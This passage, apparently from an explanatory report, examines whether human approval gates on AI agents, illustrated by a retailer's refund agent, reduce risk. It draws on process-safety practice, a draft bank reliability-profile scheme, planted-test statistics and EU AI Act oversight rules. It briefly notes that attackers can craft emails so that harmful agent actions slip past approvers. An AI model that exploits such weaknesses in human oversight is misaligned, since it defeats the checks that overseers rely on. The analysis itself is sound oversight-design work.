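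An alarm normally sounds because something is wrong, and HSE's guidance is that plants should not raise one for anything that does not deserve the operator's attention. A permission prompt appears whether or not anything is wrong, so the clerk has to find the few bad refunds among a thousand.

In the drills that Bridges and Clark describe at three chemical companies, a supervisor or engineer handed the operator a card describing an alarm, then timed the response. This measures how well people deal with a problem once they know about it. But the clerk's main task is to notice the problem, after which refusing takes one click. The retailer therefore can't use the operator's factor of 10, even if it meets every condition in the table above.

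Unlike an operator monitoring a chemical plant, a person approving an agent's actions may also face deliberate deception. An attacker can rewrite an email until the refund it produces looks ordinary, so a catch rate that the retailer measured on honest mistakes may greatly overstate the share of attacks that approvers would catch.

Independence is also doubtful when the approver relies on the agent's own account. If the agent has confused two customers with the same surname, its explanation will probably contain the same confusion. Plants have a similar problem because operators both run the process and respond when it goes wrong. HSE's Health and Safety Laboratory (2016) said it is difficult to show that an operator's tasks are independent, and warned that LOPA is not well suited to complex systems.

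An approval gate is safer to ignore than an alarm. A tank overflows if its operator ignores the alarm, but a properly designed approval prompt holds a refund until the clerk responds. An overwhelmed clerk can therefore prevent harm by doing nothing, although some customers will be annoyed by the wait. This advantage disappears if the clerk approves everything to clear the queue.

### Credit that has to be earned

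A middle position gives approval no credit by default but lets an organisation earn some with evidence. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft, proposes such a system for banks and other financial firms. Its lead author, Mike Hsu, formerly headed the US agency that supervises national banks. The proposed system describes each agent as installed at a particular firm, including the agent's tools, permissions and controls.

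The profile keeps the agent's autonomy separate from what the agent can do. Autonomy runs from T0, where the agent can only read or suggest, to T4, where it acts within fixed limits without anyone's approval at the time. At T2, a person approves every material action. At T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help only when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard.

Actions have their own scale of 12 classes, mostly ordered by how hard the actions are to reverse. Moving funds stays in the same class no matter who approves it. Judging by actions alone, Hsu and colleagues consider an unsupervised, read-only agent less risky than one that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval.

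A firm can claim T2 only if its approval log shows that reviewers take time over their decisions, and that they sometimes edit and sometimes reject what the agent proposes. If the log shows that reviewers consistently approve by reflex, the agent counts as T3 even with approval switched on. Hsu and colleagues also suggest testing reviewers with planted proposals, like the retailer's planted refunds.

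Planted tests should count the most. Refusal rates are ambiguous, since careful and careless reviewers can both approve 97% of prompts. Review times can mislead because a clerk may leave a prompt open while doing something else. A clerk whose bonus depended on the edit rate could change a comma in every email. These measures are more useful as warnings. A clerk who approves 200 refunds in a row at two seconds each has almost certainly stopped reading, and the retailer can act on that without waiting for the next planted refund.

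Hsu and colleagues set no minimum catch rate or review time, so the retailer has to choose its own. It could base the credit on how many planted refunds the clerk refuses in a row. A clerk with a 90% catch rate would refuse 29 in a row less than 5% of the time, so a run of 29 is good evidence that the clerk's rate is above 90%. Showing that the rate is above a lower threshold would take fewer tests.

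| Planted refunds refused in a row | Catch rate supported | Factor at full coverage | Time at one a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 2 | 5 weeks |
| 11 | 75% | 4 | 11 weeks |
| 29 | 90% | 10 | About 7 months |
| 299 | 99% | 100 | Almost 6 years |

A single miss raises the number of tests needed for a factor of 10 from 29 to 46. The retailer should decide how many tests to run before it starts, because a clerk who can keep trying will eventually pass by luck. If several clerks share the work, each needs a separate record.

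The table also gives a practical reason to cap the credit at a factor of 10. Few shops could run enough tests to support a factor of 100, and the clerk, the screen and the agent would all have changed by the time they finished. HSE's limits for operators suggest a similar cap, although they apply to a task that differs in the ways described above.

If the clerk refuses 11 planted refunds in a row, the retailer could divide the refund tool's exposure of 5,000 dollars a month by 4 and record a residual exposure of 1,250 dollars a month. The tool stays in the high tier and its inherent score does not change. The estimate holds only if the planted refunds resemble the real harmful ones, including the large ones that account for most of the money. The retailer also shouldn't apply the reduction to harm the clerk might cause on purpose.

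The credit needs an expiry date. In Hsu and colleagues' proposed system, each profile is valid for a fixed period and lists the changes that would end it sooner, such as a more consequential type of action, the removal of an important control, or a new model that might behave differently. The retailer could add to that list a new clerk, a redesigned prompt and a doubling of the queue. When the credit lapses, the factor returns to 1 and the recorded exposure to 5,000 dollars, but the gate stays in place while somebody runs new tests.

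Hsu and colleagues would let firms with lower-risk agents rely on their own documents or tests, and suggest an independent assessor for higher-risk agents. Even the assessor would need the firm's approval logs, because a laboratory test can't show how carefully people approve real work. The draft reports no trial in which profiles reduced losses, so the case for earned credit rests on its logic and on the precedent of process safety. The main drawback of earned credit is the work of testing, which may not be worthwhile for a tool with an exposure of 50 dollars a month. In that case the retailer can keep the gate and claim no credit.

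### What the EU AI Act requires

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override it, and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output.

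The article covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. An agent that issues refunds for lamps would probably fall outside it. Oversight of high-risk systems must match their risk, level of autonomy and context. The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

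Neither provision makes a person approve every action. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) notes that Article 14 requires a human to be able to override the system but doesn't require one to be present. Article 14's closest rule to an approval gate covers certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

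Article 14 also contains no explicit duty to measure whether oversight works. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) nevertheless argues that a provider needs to do more than build the controls and write instructions that warn about automation bias. It argues that the word "effectively" makes effectiveness the legal standard, so the requirement would be meaningless if nobody assessed whether the measures had worked. On that view, actual cases of automation bias could be evidence that a provider had failed in its duty.

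The second reading fits the purpose of the article better, but it is an interpretation, and the text sets no catch rate for a court to apply. Warnings alone are unlikely to be enough. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites a trial in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

These rules do not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules for high-risk uses listed in Annex III start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028. Lawmakers postponed both dates in 2026, partly because technical standards were late. Companies that follow the finished standards will be presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one,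 on quality management, so companies still have no official standard for testing whether an overseer catches mistakes.
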